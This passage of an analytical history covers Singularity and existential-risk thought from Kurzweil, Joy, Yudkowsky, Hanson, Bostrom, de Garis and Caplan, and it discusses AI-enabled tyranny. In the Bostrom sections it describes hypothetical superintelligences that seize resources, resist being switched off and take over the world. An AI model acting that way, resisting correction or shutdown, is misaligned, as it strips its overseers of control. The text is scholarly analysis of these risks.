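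Like the hardware estimates in Bostrom's FAQ, this calculation leaves out the software. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces the 2045 date to an extrapolation of hardware plus a guess about how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society. Kurzweil expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. Even if the hardware curve is right, it doesn't show that human affairs would be transformed at a billion times rather than at ten times or a trillion.

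The 2001 essay also contains a forecast that readers could check almost at once. Kurzweil argued that the economic growth of the 1990s was not a bubble, and that share prices should triple once investors understood exponential growth, though he expected some speculative fever and market corrections. By 2005 he wrote that the rise in share prices between 1997 and 2000 had far exceeded what even exponential growth could justify, while internet use had kept growing smoothly through boom and bust. He may have been right about the technology both times. But his curve for internet use did not show what investors would pay for an internet company, and it seems even less likely to show how a government will use the internet.

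### From faster progress to a good outcome

The law concerns speed, so Kurzweil needed further arguments to show that people would benefit. The first was that prices would fall. He estimated that the cost of information technology halves every year, and that a new product at first works badly and only the rich can afford it, but eventually works well and costs almost nothing. Mobile phones were his main example. In 2005 he thought this process took about a decade, and he expected it to take five years by 2015 and two or three by 2025. He concluded that everyone would eventually be wealthy, because nearly everything of value would become a form of information technology.

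Falling prices spread useful things, and a poor farmer with a phone is better off even if a banker has a better one. But power over other people depends on having more than they do. If the price of computing halves, a citizen with $1,000 can buy twice as much, but so can a police force with $1 billion, which still has a million times more. The shorter delay before poorer people get a technology may not help either. On Kurzweil's figures, the wait roughly halves every decade while overall progress doubles in speed, so latecomers would stay just as many "years of progress" behind. His curve does suggest a narrowing gap if only raw computing speed is counted.

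He also cited AIDS drugs, whose price had fallen from tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year to about a hundred in poor countries. This was a real success, but much of the fall came from generic manufacturers and from campaigners who were free to organise and put pressure on governments and drug companies.

Kurzweil's second argument is that humans will merge with AI and therefore face no rival species. He expected robots the size of blood cells, which he called nanobots, to enter the brain through its capillaries and connect neurons to computers. At first they would provide virtual reality and better memory. Because the artificial part of a person's mind would keep improving while the biological part did not, he expected it to do most of the thinking in the 2030s. He considered the resulting civilisation human, since humans would have built it and would be part of it.

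If everyone merged with machines at about the same time, this would largely remove the fear of machines with alien goals, but it would do much less to reduce the fear of other people. Vinge had already reported a reviewer's warning that enhancement could create a sinister elite, and if generals merged before farmers did, they would gain an advantage they might not want to share. Kurzweil predicted that superhuman minds would seem like "transcendent servants" to people who refuse to merge, and that satisfying their wishes would take up only a trivial part of the minds' capacity. The people who refuse could have pleasant lives, but Kurzweil gave them no way to make the vastly stronger minds keep serving them.

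His third argument is that defences will improve as fast as threats. His test case is the computer virus, which replicates itself and which some people had expected to destroy the networks it lived in. Kurzweil (2000) wrote in *Promise + Peril* that antivirus software and the people who maintain it had kept the damage to less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He added that people would work much harder against a threat that could kill them. The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quotes him as saying "there is no alternative" to this race between dangers and defences.

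The comparison leaves out how people recover from computer viruses. A company that loses its files can restore a copy and install a better filter. Antivirus firms improved through thousands of such failures. Nobody can restore a population after an engineered plague, so defences against one may have to work the first time.

### The dangers Kurzweil accepted

Kurzweil gave a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* to what he called the deeply intertwined promise and peril of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. In his answers about the book, he put engineered viruses first among the dangers because that danger already existed. A terrorist might create a virus that combined easy transmission, high mortality and a long incubation period, using tools far more widespread than those for building an atomic bomb. He had proposed to Congress a system to sequence a new virus, design a treatment and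 produce it quickly.

Kurzweil turned next to self-replicating nanobots, which could spread like a cancer through the whole physical world if the mechanism that limits their copying failed. He proposed an immune system of protective nanobots, which would also have to replicate. Strong AI would in turn protect people from hostile nanobots. When the imagined questioner asked what would protect people from a hostile AI, Kurzweil answered that it would have to be "a yet more intelligent AI", and that the more intelligent civilisation had historically prevailed.

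This last reply covers only which side would win, and people might not like the winner. European empires often defeated societies with weaker technology, and the defeated generally did not think that victory justified the conquest. The nanobot immune system raises a related problem, because someone must decide what it should attack. A government that controlled protective machines in every room and bloodstream could program them to attack dissidents.

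Kurzweil was aware of a similar danger. In his 2001 essay he warned that a government, an extremist group or a clever individual could put trillions of undetectable nanobots into a population's food or water. These machines could monitor, influence "and even control our thoughts and actions". He also warned that someone might hack the nanobots that people had willingly put in their brains. This tyranny would go further than Drexler's automated state, whose subjects could at least hate their rulers in private. Yet Kurzweil responded only briefly, writing that privacy and security would become more urgent and that he expected the constructive uses to dominate, as he believed they already did.

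### Joy's warning and the passage on elite rule

Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, traced his alarm to the day in 1998 when he met Kurzweil at a technology conference. Joy (2000) wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us* that Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out. Joy was most troubled by a long passage in it that Kurzweil had quoted from another writer.

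The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two possibilities. People may hand over all decisions to the machines and come to depend on them so completely that switching them off would be suicide. Or humans may stay in control, in which case an ordinary person might control his own car or computer, while a tiny elite controls the large systems. The writer argues that elites already have much of this control, but that they will have better techniques for managing the masses and will no longer need their work.

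The outcome depends on the character of the elite. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A more humane one might use propaganda or biology to lower the birth rate until the masses die out. A soft-hearted one might look after everybody, supply wholesome hobbies and give "treatment" to anyone dissatisfied. People in that society might be happy, but they would not be free, and the writer compares them to domestic animals.

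Joy learned only after turning the page that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy regarded Kaczynski as a criminal but thought the reasoning in this passage deserved an answer. Its main argument is similar to Drexler's in 1986, that rulers who do not need workers have lost a reason to keep them alive, so it does not depend on Kaczynski's authority. Its weakest point is the assumption that the elite would be united. Rival factions might court the masses for support, as parties do in democracies, but that would help only if the masses still had something to offer a faction, such as votes that count.

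The soft-hearted elite is also uncomfortably similar to Kurzweil's transcendent servants. In both cases, much stronger minds meet the needs of ordinary people with little effort. The two are supposed to differ in who serves whom, and ordinary people could best test this by asking for something their benefactors did not want to give.

Joy wrote more about extinction than about oppression. He feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups cause destruction that had once required a state, because a self-replicating weapon can multiply after its release. He reported that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". That forecast allows for a very large chance of disaster, and Joy did not find it reassuring. He proposed that humanity relinquish the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, with inspections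 like those for biological weapons but on a much larger scale. He acknowledged that these would conflict with privacy and commercial secrecy.

### Would giving up the technologies require a tyranny?

Kurzweil often found himself on Joy's side when other people called these technologies impossible. At one event, a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, and Kurzweil answered that a hundred years of progress would take only 25. But he objected to Joy's remedy. In *Promise + Peril*, his reply to Joy, he argued that banning a broad field would deprive sick people of cures, amount to economic suicide for any country that did it, and drive research underground. He warned that terrorists would then have the expertise and responsible scientists would lack the tools to stop them.

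Other readers were less sympathetic to Joy. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More called Joy's thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on the subject. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid compared the debate with the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. Neither had happened by 2000, which is a fair warning against confident predictions, though the world still had enough nuclear weapons for an apocalypse.

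Kurzweil did support what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as an agreement among scientists not to build machines that can replicate in the natural environment. He also liked a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which machines don't carry their own copying instructions and must get them from a secure central server. Cutting off the server would stop runaway replication, but it would also stop everyone else's machines, so whoever ran the server could halt an economy built on nanotechnology.

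By 2003 he had added a more political argument against Joy. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, he told Congress that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up practically all technology, which "would require a Brave New World totalitarian scenario". The Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* made the same claim about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together. *The Singularity Is Near* has a section called "Totalitarian Relinquishment".

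If Kurzweil is right that these technologies arise from thousands of small improvements in ordinary industries, a government that wanted to stop them all would have to watch nearly every laboratory and workshop. The claim that a ban would require totalitarian rule is much less convincing when the ban is narrow. Many democracies forbid the cloning of human babies, and most states have joined treaties against chemical and biological weapons, without becoming totalitarian. How much surveillance a ban needs depends largely on how easily people could hide the forbidden work. A factory for advanced chips is hard to hide because it is large, expensive and dependent on foreign suppliers, but a dangerous virus might come from a college laboratory.

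Allowing the technologies may also require extensive surveillance. Kurzweil believed that any college laboratory could soon make a pathogen worse than a nuclear weapon. If he was right, the police would have a strong reason to monitor those laboratories. He accepted part of this, and included computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement among his protections. He noted that intelligence agencies were already scanning large numbers of telephone calls for particular words, and he called the balance between privacy and protection one of many profound challenges. He used the fear of tyranny to argue against Joy's policy, but did not explain how his own policy would avoid tyranny.

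### An economy without rulers

Kurzweil liked to explain exponential growth with the legend of the man who invented chess. Offered a reward by the emperor of China, the inventor asked for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. In one version the 63 doublings bankrupt the emperor. In another, which Kurzweil also mentioned, the inventor is beheaded. The growth is the same in both, so the ending depends on whether the emperor has to keep his promise.

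His equations have the same limitation. Their variables are computing power, knowledge, spending and time, none of which shows who owns the computers or gives the orders. The spending term, *N*, is a total for the whole world. If one government's share of it rose from a tenth to nine-tenths while the total grew as before, the equations would yield the same curve, even though that government might then have nobody left to fear. The curve would also be the same if every computer belonged to a cooperative of its users.

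Kurzweil inadvertently supplied evidence for this. Asked whether war or intolerance might prevent the Singularity, he replied that the twentieth century had seen a great deal of both, and relatively little democracy until late in the century, but that these problems "had no effect on the law of accelerating returns". He meant this as reassurance that progress would continue. But if he was right, computing improves just as fast when dictators rule much of the world, so tyranny would not necessarily cause the technical stagnation that might weaken it. If free societies do innovate faster, tyranny might have a built-in weakness, but the smooth curve of progress would then depend on politics.

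Kurzweil also made a political argument, separate from his equations. In *Promise + Peril* he credited computing and communication technologies with much of the trend towards democracy, because they give individuals more power. This was plausible at the time, as dozens of countries had become more democratic since the 1970s, and photocopiers, fax machines and satellite television had made censorship harder. But those machines could only copy and transmit messages, so a censor still needed people to read what everyone wrote, which cheap AI could do instead. When Kurzweil returned to his optimistic case in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), there was much more evidence about how governments use such technology.

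## How tyranny and hostile machines were classed as existential risks, 2000 to 2008

Kurzweil forecast the Singularity, but some transhumanists intended to bring it about. In *SITE*, an email sent on 1 January, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a plan to reach it through open-source AI, with a target date of 2010. He wrote in the plan, *The Plan to Singularity*, that he planned to spend his life making this future real.

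### From hastening the Singularity to designing its goals

In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000, revised April 2001), Yudkowsky explained why he wanted superintelligence built quickly. He expected nanotechnology to lead to a very short global war. He thought somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and he wanted the superintelligence to come first because it could at least have a conscience. He also thought that any government strong enough to delay the work would drive it into secrecy, where rogue states or terrorists would probably finish it.

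People would also die during a delay. Yudkowsky noted that 150,000 people die every day, and he wanted his four living grandparents to survive until the Singularity. At that rate, about 55 million people would die in a year's delay. But an earlier Singularity would save them only if it went well. About six billion people were alive in 2000, so a year of careful work that raised everyone's chance of survival by one percentage point would have saved about 60 million lives in expectation, more than the delay would have lost. The argument for haste therefore holds only if extra care would achieve very little.

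Yudkowsky did think so at that time. He also dismissed the fear that the first group to build such a machine would rule everyone else, arguing that forces of that size would affect all humans in the same way, like a tidal wave washing across a pond. But unlike a tidal wave, a machine that follows instructions can affect its owner very differently from other people, because the owner directs it. Yudkowsky did refuse the name "Singularitarian" to anyone who wanted a private Singularity, which is a sensible rule for a movement but is unlikely to deter a dictator.

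Yudkowsky already expresses some doubt in the revised text. He recalled that he had once been sure a superintelligence would be super-ethical. He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether its ethics would look like kindness to us. He wrote that even if every superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating one might still be a goal people could share, since they would die making something better.

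In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky then treated benevolence as a feature that engineers must design, partly because an AI's psychology is likely to differ from a human's. He later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete" on his website. He added that the goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself may determine the future of intelligent life from Earth. If so, being first matters enormously, and a hasty builder might permanently set the wrong goals.

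### Why intelligence might not bring kindness

The case for this later view has three steps. The first is that goals and intelligence can vary independently, as Bostrom had argued in 1998. A chess program has one part that works out where moves will lead and another that scores the resulting positions. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores, the program will search for losing moves as skilfully as it once searched for winning ones.

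Even if a superintelligence discovered objective moral truths, as someone who believes in them might expect, it might not care about them. A good swindler understands how his victims will feel and uses that knowledge to rob them. But the chess example shows only that a clever machine could have almost any goal. How likely it is to have a cruel or indifferent one depends on how people build it.

The second step is that most goals give a machine reasons to acquire resources. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagined people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine kills people because they are in the way or made of material it can use for more computers, not because it hates them. It would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it could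 then no longer work on the problem.

These reasons are weaker for a machine with a modest goal. A machine whose only goal is to add two numbers on one computer and then stop has little use for the matter in Jupiter. Engineers might try to build only machines with modest goals, but a customer who wants a disease cured or a war won is asking for a larger goal. The reasons for acquiring resources also apply to people, since nearly any ruler can pursue his aims better with more land, money and soldiers. Rulers usually want other things too, such as a quiet old age, which may restrain them.

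The first two steps explain how a hostile machine could arise, and the third concerns whether its makers would have time to correct it. Engineers normally learn from failures, as when investigators study a crashed aeroplane and the makers change the next one. If a machine with slightly wrong goals becomes superintelligent within days, it may be able to prevent its makers from correcting it before they notice the mistake. If the same change takes twenty years, they may see many smaller failures first and repair them.

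### Hanson's objection

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about that third step in a 2008 blog exchange, mainly about whether a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" imitates the sound of something taking off suddenly.

Hanson, an economist, looked at earlier accelerations in economic growth. The world economy doubled about once every thousand years under farming and has doubled about every fifteen years under industry, yet no single farm or factory took over the world. Improvements spread as people traded, moved and copied one another, and every inventor relied on thousands of other people's inventions. Hanson expected machine intelligence to develop in much the same way. He thought a capable mind consists mostly of a great many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, so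 no single clever design would let a team do without everyone else's work. He thought growth might become extremely fast, but that many firms and countries would share in it.

Yudkowsky replied that all these examples involve human brains of roughly one design. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and not very different in structure, but humans build cities and chimpanzees cannot catch up by copying them. An AI that redesigned its own way of thinking might open a similar gap from inside one laboratory. Trade might not close the gap, because AIs with different designs might be unable to use each other's internal improvements. Hanson had a good answer to the chimpanzee comparison. He argued that humans owe much of their success to sharing what they learn, which again makes progress look like the work of many minds.

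Yudkowsky later identified the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more a mind improves when it uses its gains in intelligence to improve itself. This is close to the quantity *k* in his comparison with nuclear fission. Nobody had measured these returns for a machine in 2008, so both men had to argue from analogies.

If Hanson is right, one machine or its owner is much less likely to suddenly rule the world. But shared growth can still be unequal. Britain industrialised first and came to rule about a quarter of the world's people, though it never had a monopoly on industry. Many competitors would also remain, which troubled Bostrom for other reasons.

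### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom published *Existential Risks* while transhumanists were still discussing Bill Joy's warning. He wanted to describe everything that could go terminally wrong between the present and a posthuman society, and he sorted the possibilities into four classes:

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth becomes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster.
- In a crunch, human life continues in some form, but people can never become posthuman.
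- In a shriek, some form of posthuman life arises, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value.

He ranked the bangs roughly by probability, mainly to start a discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, and nuclear war second. Third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody will switch off, and fourth was a badly programmed superintelligence. He thought that a crunch was much less likely than a bang, but that shrieks had "substantial probability". He also thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. In the FAQ a year later, he mentioned an equally subjective figure of 20 per cent.

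The first of Bostrom's shrieks is a takeover by an upload. A mind running on a computer is much easier to improve than a brain, because its owner can run it faster, give it more processors or tidy up its structure. A sufficiently improved upload could then find ways to improve itself further, and keep doing so as it got smarter. If this happened suddenly, one upload might become superhuman while everyone else remained at a human level. It could invent weapons that nobody else understood and prevent other people from uploading. Bostrom wrote that the world might then reflect the preferences of one egoist, which in the worst case would be worse than worthless.

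Sandberg had objected in 1998 that a small group lacks specialists. An upload could partly overcome this by copying itself and having each copy study a different subject. But the copies would need computers, electricity and time to learn, so other people might notice them. The copies might also stop agreeing with one another, as identical twins do.

Bostrom's second shriek is a flawed superintelligence. He had already listed one among the bangs, the calculating machine, whose faulty goals lead it to destroy people. A machine told to keep everybody content might instead keep all of us alive and permanently drugged. Its makers may have meant well, but even a small error would matter if the machine could prevent anyone from correcting it.

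Bostrom's third shriek is a repressive totalitarian regime that governs the whole world. He imagined it as intolerant, guided by mistaken religious or ethical convictions, and stable enough to last. It would permit only a very small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain. A small group might set it up by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals.

A world tyranny can also be a crunch. If a fundamentalist movement took power worldwide and used advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolts, it might stop all progress towards posthuman life. Bostrom compared this to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. A tyranny that forbids the technology needed for posthuman life might be as harsh to live under as one that uses it and keeps most of its benefits from people, but only the second kind belongs to a Negative Singularity.

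### Why a lasting tyranny ranks with extinction

Bostrom explained existential risks with a grid that sorts disasters by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. Among personal disasters, a car theft is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. Among local ones, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal.

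Bostrom used "terminal" both for risks that kill their victims and for those that drastically and irreversibly reduce a victim's potential to live the sort of life he wants, such as a lifetime prison sentence. A permanent world tyranny fits the second sense on a larger scale, because its subjects and all their descendants would be alive but would have lost nearly every chance of the lives they would have chosen. But Bostrom classed a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as a horrible but endurable global disaster, because humanity could eventually recover.

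Whether a tyranny counts as an existential disaster therefore depends almost entirely on whether it is permanent, which has some strange results. A regime that tortured people for three hundred years and then fell would not count, while a fairly mild one that permanently blocked most of humanity's possibilities would. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for setting the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that mass suffering without extinction falls into a lesser class. The criticism is fair for past tyrannies, but it overlooks permanent ones, which meet his standard without killing everybody.

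Bostrom's standard also assumes much of transhumanism. Under it, a million years of happy life at the technical level of 2002 would be an existential disaster of the class he called crunches, though many people would call it a success. He acknowledged that identifying shrieks requires deciding what is desirable. If what matters most is that the people now alive become posthuman, he noted, even a smooth transition that arrived eighty years late would count as a shriek. He left that problem open. Classing a lasting tyranny as a disaster is less controversial, because people with very different ideals can agree that they do not want to live under one.

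Bostrom's advice for avoiding these disasters carries a political risk. His rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Taken literally, this includes a world dictatorship that eventually ends. Bostrom said that the rule was not absolute and that other moral aims matter too. But he also argued that a powerful state or coalition might have to attack a country that refused to regulate dangerous nanotechnology, even if that country had not used violence. He wanted no more force than necessary, and perhaps compensation for the people it harmed. A government that wished to dominate its neighbours could make the same argument in bad faith, and few outsiders could check its claims about a secret laboratory.

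### How competition could breed out what people value

The whimper that worried Bostrom most could happen without a tyrant or a faulty machine. He outlined the argument in an appendix to *Existential Risks* and developed it in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Human evolution is slow largely because each generation takes at least about fifteen years. Uploads and machine minds could reproduce almost immediately and alter themselves on purpose, so any trait that helped them compete might spread very quickly.

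Music, jokes and friendship might not be among those traits. Suppose two populations of uploads start at the same size and work for a living. One invests all its income in making more uploads and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other spends a tenth of its income on hobbies and grows by 9 per cent. After a century the first population is about two and a half times as large as the second. After a thousand years it is more than nine thousand times as large, and almost no one alive has hobbies.

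The hobbyists in this example have a smaller share of the world but have not become poorer. Bostrom distinguished this from the case where a type loses what it owns until it dies out. Nearly perfect property rights would protect hobbyists from dying out this way, but he thought such rights would be hard to enforce over cosmic distances. Without them, the more efficient types could take over the hobbyists' resources, and he warned that those types might not even be conscious.

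Bostrom accepted that competition can favour things we value, since evolution produced people who enjoy music and play. He explained play as something that helped our ancestors survive, but saw no guarantee that the same would hold for machine minds. An ape that never plays may fail to learn how to get on with other apes, whereas an upload could perhaps copy the necessary skills from a file.

People could try to change the competition by taxing those who have no hobbies. But societies without such a tax would grow faster than those with one and eventually outcompete them. Bostrom concluded that the only reliable way to avoid a whimper might be to have a singleton, a single independent agent at the highest level.

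### The singleton as protector and tyrant

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) describes a singleton as having the power to prevent any threat to its supremacy and effective control over the major features of its territory, including taxes and who gets which land. A singleton could be a government, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and punish everybody else. A machine could enforce only a few background rules, so discreetly that people would hardly notice it from day to day.

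Any of these singletons could solve problems that rivals cannot solve separately. It could end an arms race between states that do not trust each other to stop, prevent a race to use up the resources of space, or impose the tax on uploads without hobbies. Bostrom added that a singleton set up in advance could keep one state or small group from using a technical lead to harm everyone else.

A world tyranny's success would depend on removing the pressures that now limit bad governments, several of which Bostrom listed. Rival states may overtake or invade a country with a ruinous economic system, and some of its people can leave. Useful inventions can enter from abroad, and the sight of a freer and richer neighbour can inspire reform or revolution. East Germans, for instance, could see what they were missing on West German television. People under a world tyranny would have no other country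 to compare with their own or move to.

To last, the regime would also have to deal with opponents at home. Bostrom thought surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might let a singleton prevent internal challenges, in which case it could be "perpetually stable". He did not explain in detail how such technologies would keep a regime in power. He also expected cryptography to make some kinds of centralised control harder to establish.

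A good singleton could reduce the danger by preserving different societies within itself. People in a region with a foolish policy could see how other regions fared and move. But the arrangement would last only as long as the singleton wanted it, since by definition nobody could force the singleton to maintain it. A constitution might bind its officials to one another, as constitutions do now, and that may be the best protection available.

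Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He pointed to a long trend from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. The trend is less steady than this suggests. The number of independent states has roughly tripled since 1945 as empires broke up, and the United Nations cannot prevent its strongest members from going to war. Bostrom might reply that a decisive lead in AI would change this, but Hanson doubted that anyone would get such a lead.

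### Brin's four futures

Brin was less willing to say which future was likely. In the 1998 debate he named three possible futures, and in his later essay *Singularities and Nightmares* he divided the Singularity into positive and negative forms. *Singularity visions* (2009), a blog post that introduced him as a guest writer, lists the four futures as self-destruction, a positive Singularity, a negative Singularity and retreat.

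Self-destruction roughly matches Bostrom's bangs, and a negative Singularity could be a shriek or a whimper. A permanent retreat into tradition would be a crunch by Bostrom's definition. Brin's view of how most past cultures treated individualists gave him reason to take such a retreat seriously. It might be gentle if nearly everyone wanted it. If inventors did not want it, someone would have to stop them, and the result could resemble the static world government that Bostrom described.

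Brin held that nobody can prove that one of these four paths is more likely than another. *Singularity visions* reports that he still thought some kind of Singularity was probably coming, though not inevitable. These views are consistent, because people often have good reason to expect what they cannot prove. His claim also doesn't imply that the four paths are equally likely, just as a doctor who cannot prove which of four diseases a patient has does not treat them as equally probable.

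His caution pleased neither camp. He wrote in an email that his "singularity friends" thought him an awful grouch, while his conservative friends thought him a "godmaker freak". In *David Brin's speculations about the future*, Brin presents the essay as a chance to avoid dangers and inspire hopeful futures, "if that's what we choose". That position gives people more to do than certainty about either outcome would, although it includes little about what happens if they choose differently.

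### De Garis and a war over the machines

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, thought that people would kill one another over this choice. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) told other Extropians about an early version of the forecast, in which those who wanted the machines would escape into space. De Garis published the forecast as a book in 2005. In *The Artilect War*, a later summary of the book, he predicted a war in the second half of the century that would kill billions.

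De Garis called the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He estimated that the brain performs 10^16 operations a second by multiplying its 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and ten signals a second. A hand-held device that stored one bit on every atom might perform 10^40, a trillion trillion times as many. He noted that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's figure and far from intelligent. His estimate therefore covered the hardware, and he relied on neuroscience to show how to make it intelligent.

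De Garis expected people to divide into Cosmists, who want to build artilects almost as a religious duty, and Terrans, who fear that artilects will one day treat humans as pests. A third group, the Cyborgs, would turn themselves into artilects by adding parts to their own brains. The Terrans would plan to strike before any artilect existed, because one would easily defeat them. They would seize control of a world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million, but the Cosmists would foresee this and have weapons ready.

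The Terrans reason that a few million deaths are better than the extinction of billions. In this story, the fear of hostile machines leads to a murderous world regime before any such machine exists. Kurzweil had warned that giving up these technologies would require totalitarian rule, and de Garis in effect described the people who would impose it. Their reasoning is also an extreme version of Bostrom's argument for pre-emptive force, without his condition that the force be no greater than necessary.

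The evidence for a war on this scale is thin. De Garis extrapolated from the death tolls of major wars, which rose from 1 million in the Napoleonic wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. If the growth between 1815 and 1945 continued at the same average rate, a war in 2090 would kill about nine billion people. But he based this trend on only three data points, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. His other evidence was that audiences at his talks usually split about evenly when he asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. But democracies divide evenly over many questions without a civil war, and a show of hands at a lecture doesn't show that people are ready to kill over the question.

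Other researchers were scornful. According to Fandom's *Hugo de Garis*, Chris Malcolm called such scenarios "entertaining science fiction horror stories", and Kevin Warwick compared them to the *Terminator* films. Neither remark is much of an argument. A more serious problem with de Garis's scenario is that he expected the rivalry between China and the United States to establish Cosmism in both countries' defence ministries, since neither could let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. If he was right, the Terrans would have to overthrow the world's strongest armies, and a war between two governments that both wanted the machines seems easier to imagine.

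Kurzweil and de Garis argued about this in a BBC programme called *Human V2.0*, with Kurzweil as the optimist. Kurzweil hopes that people will merge with their machines, which would make him a Cyborg in de Garis's scheme. Some Cyborgs think that if everyone merged, there would be nothing left to fight about. De Garis thought that Terrans would see almost no difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect, and that seeing more Cyborgs in daily life would make them attack sooner.

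## How AI surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent, 2008 to 2026

Bostrom thought that surveillance and mind control might keep a world government in power forever, but he did not explain in detail how. The economist Bryan Caplan gave a fuller account in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He asked why the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended and whether a later one could avoid their fate.

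Caplan agreed that better surveillance, such as the two-way television sets in George Orwell's *1984*, would make dissent easier to root out, but he doubted that it would make totalitarianism last longer. He thought these regimes changed when their own leaders lost faith in them, and that ordinary dissenters had little to do with it. If he was right, AI surveillance could make a tyranny permanent only by also keeping the ruler's colleagues and heirs from changing the regime.

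### What ended the totalitarian regimes

Caplan used "totalitarian" for a regime that tries to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. Such a regime needs an ideology that covers everything, a single party, police terror, and control of the army, the media and the economy. He cited estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. Authoritarian regimes, which demand obedience but control less of people's lives, have proved much more durable, and he thought they might still be the most common form of government.

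Only Nazi Germany fell to an invader. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a more cautious foreign policy. Caplan concluded that a less aggressive Hitler would probably have ruled for life, as Stalin and Mao did.

The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened only after Stalin and Mao died. Nikita Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. He also admitted some of Stalin's crimes, which demoralised the party. Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985 and began moderate reforms, but soon lost control of them. In China, Deng Xiaoping let peasants farm for themselves and moved towards a market economy within a few years of Mao's death.

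Caplan argued that these systems collapsed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He rejected the common view that they collapsed because they did not work, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. This is persuasive about famine, but economic failure may still have changed the leaders' minds, as Gorbachev had to pay for an arms race with a much richer country.

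Caplan thought the main reason totalitarian rulers' successors softened was probably that they saw people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime can prevent this comparison by shutting out the world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk.

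North Korea has lived with that choice for longer than Caplan's argument might suggest. Power has passed from father to son twice without the regime softening much, and its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous. A poor and isolated regime may need only one strong deterrent to survive beside much richer neighbours.

Rulers also depend on the people who carry out their orders. Caplan wrote mainly about "closet sceptics" who hide their doubts until they reach the top of the party, but soldiers and policemen can have doubts too. In December 1989 the Romanian army joined the protesters, and within days a firing squad shot the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. When hard-liners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the parliament building where their opponents had gathered.

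The historical evidence comes from very few cases. Caplan acknowledged that the collapses of the Soviet bloc regimes were so connected that they basically count as one observation. History therefore gives only weak support to any general rule about how such regimes end.

### How each weakness might be repaired

Caplan expected technology to help most with choosing reliable successors. Brain scans might reveal an official's hidden doubts, and new psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive. Because political orientation is partly inherited, a regime might use genetic tests to keep independent thinkers out of the party. A more ambitious regime might breed loyal citizens and raise them in state orphanages. He noted that a regime with a docile population could use much less violence than in the past, as in Huxley's *Brave New World*.

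Such tests would not have to be perfect. Suppose a test catches nine out of ten sceptics, and an official must pass it before each of five promotions. If the results are independent, a sceptic's chance of reaching the top is one in 100,000. But the same skilful liars may fool the test every time, and then one sceptic in ten would still get through. The tests might also have missed Gorbachev, who had served the party loyally for about thirty years and may not have known in advance what he would do.

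Rulers could use AI as a cheaper alternative to the brain scan. A system that had processed everything an official had written or said since his schooldays might detect a change of tone long before his colleagues did. Surveillance could therefore play a larger role than Caplan allowed. He was thinking of screens that watch the public, but a ruler could use the same tools on his own ministers.

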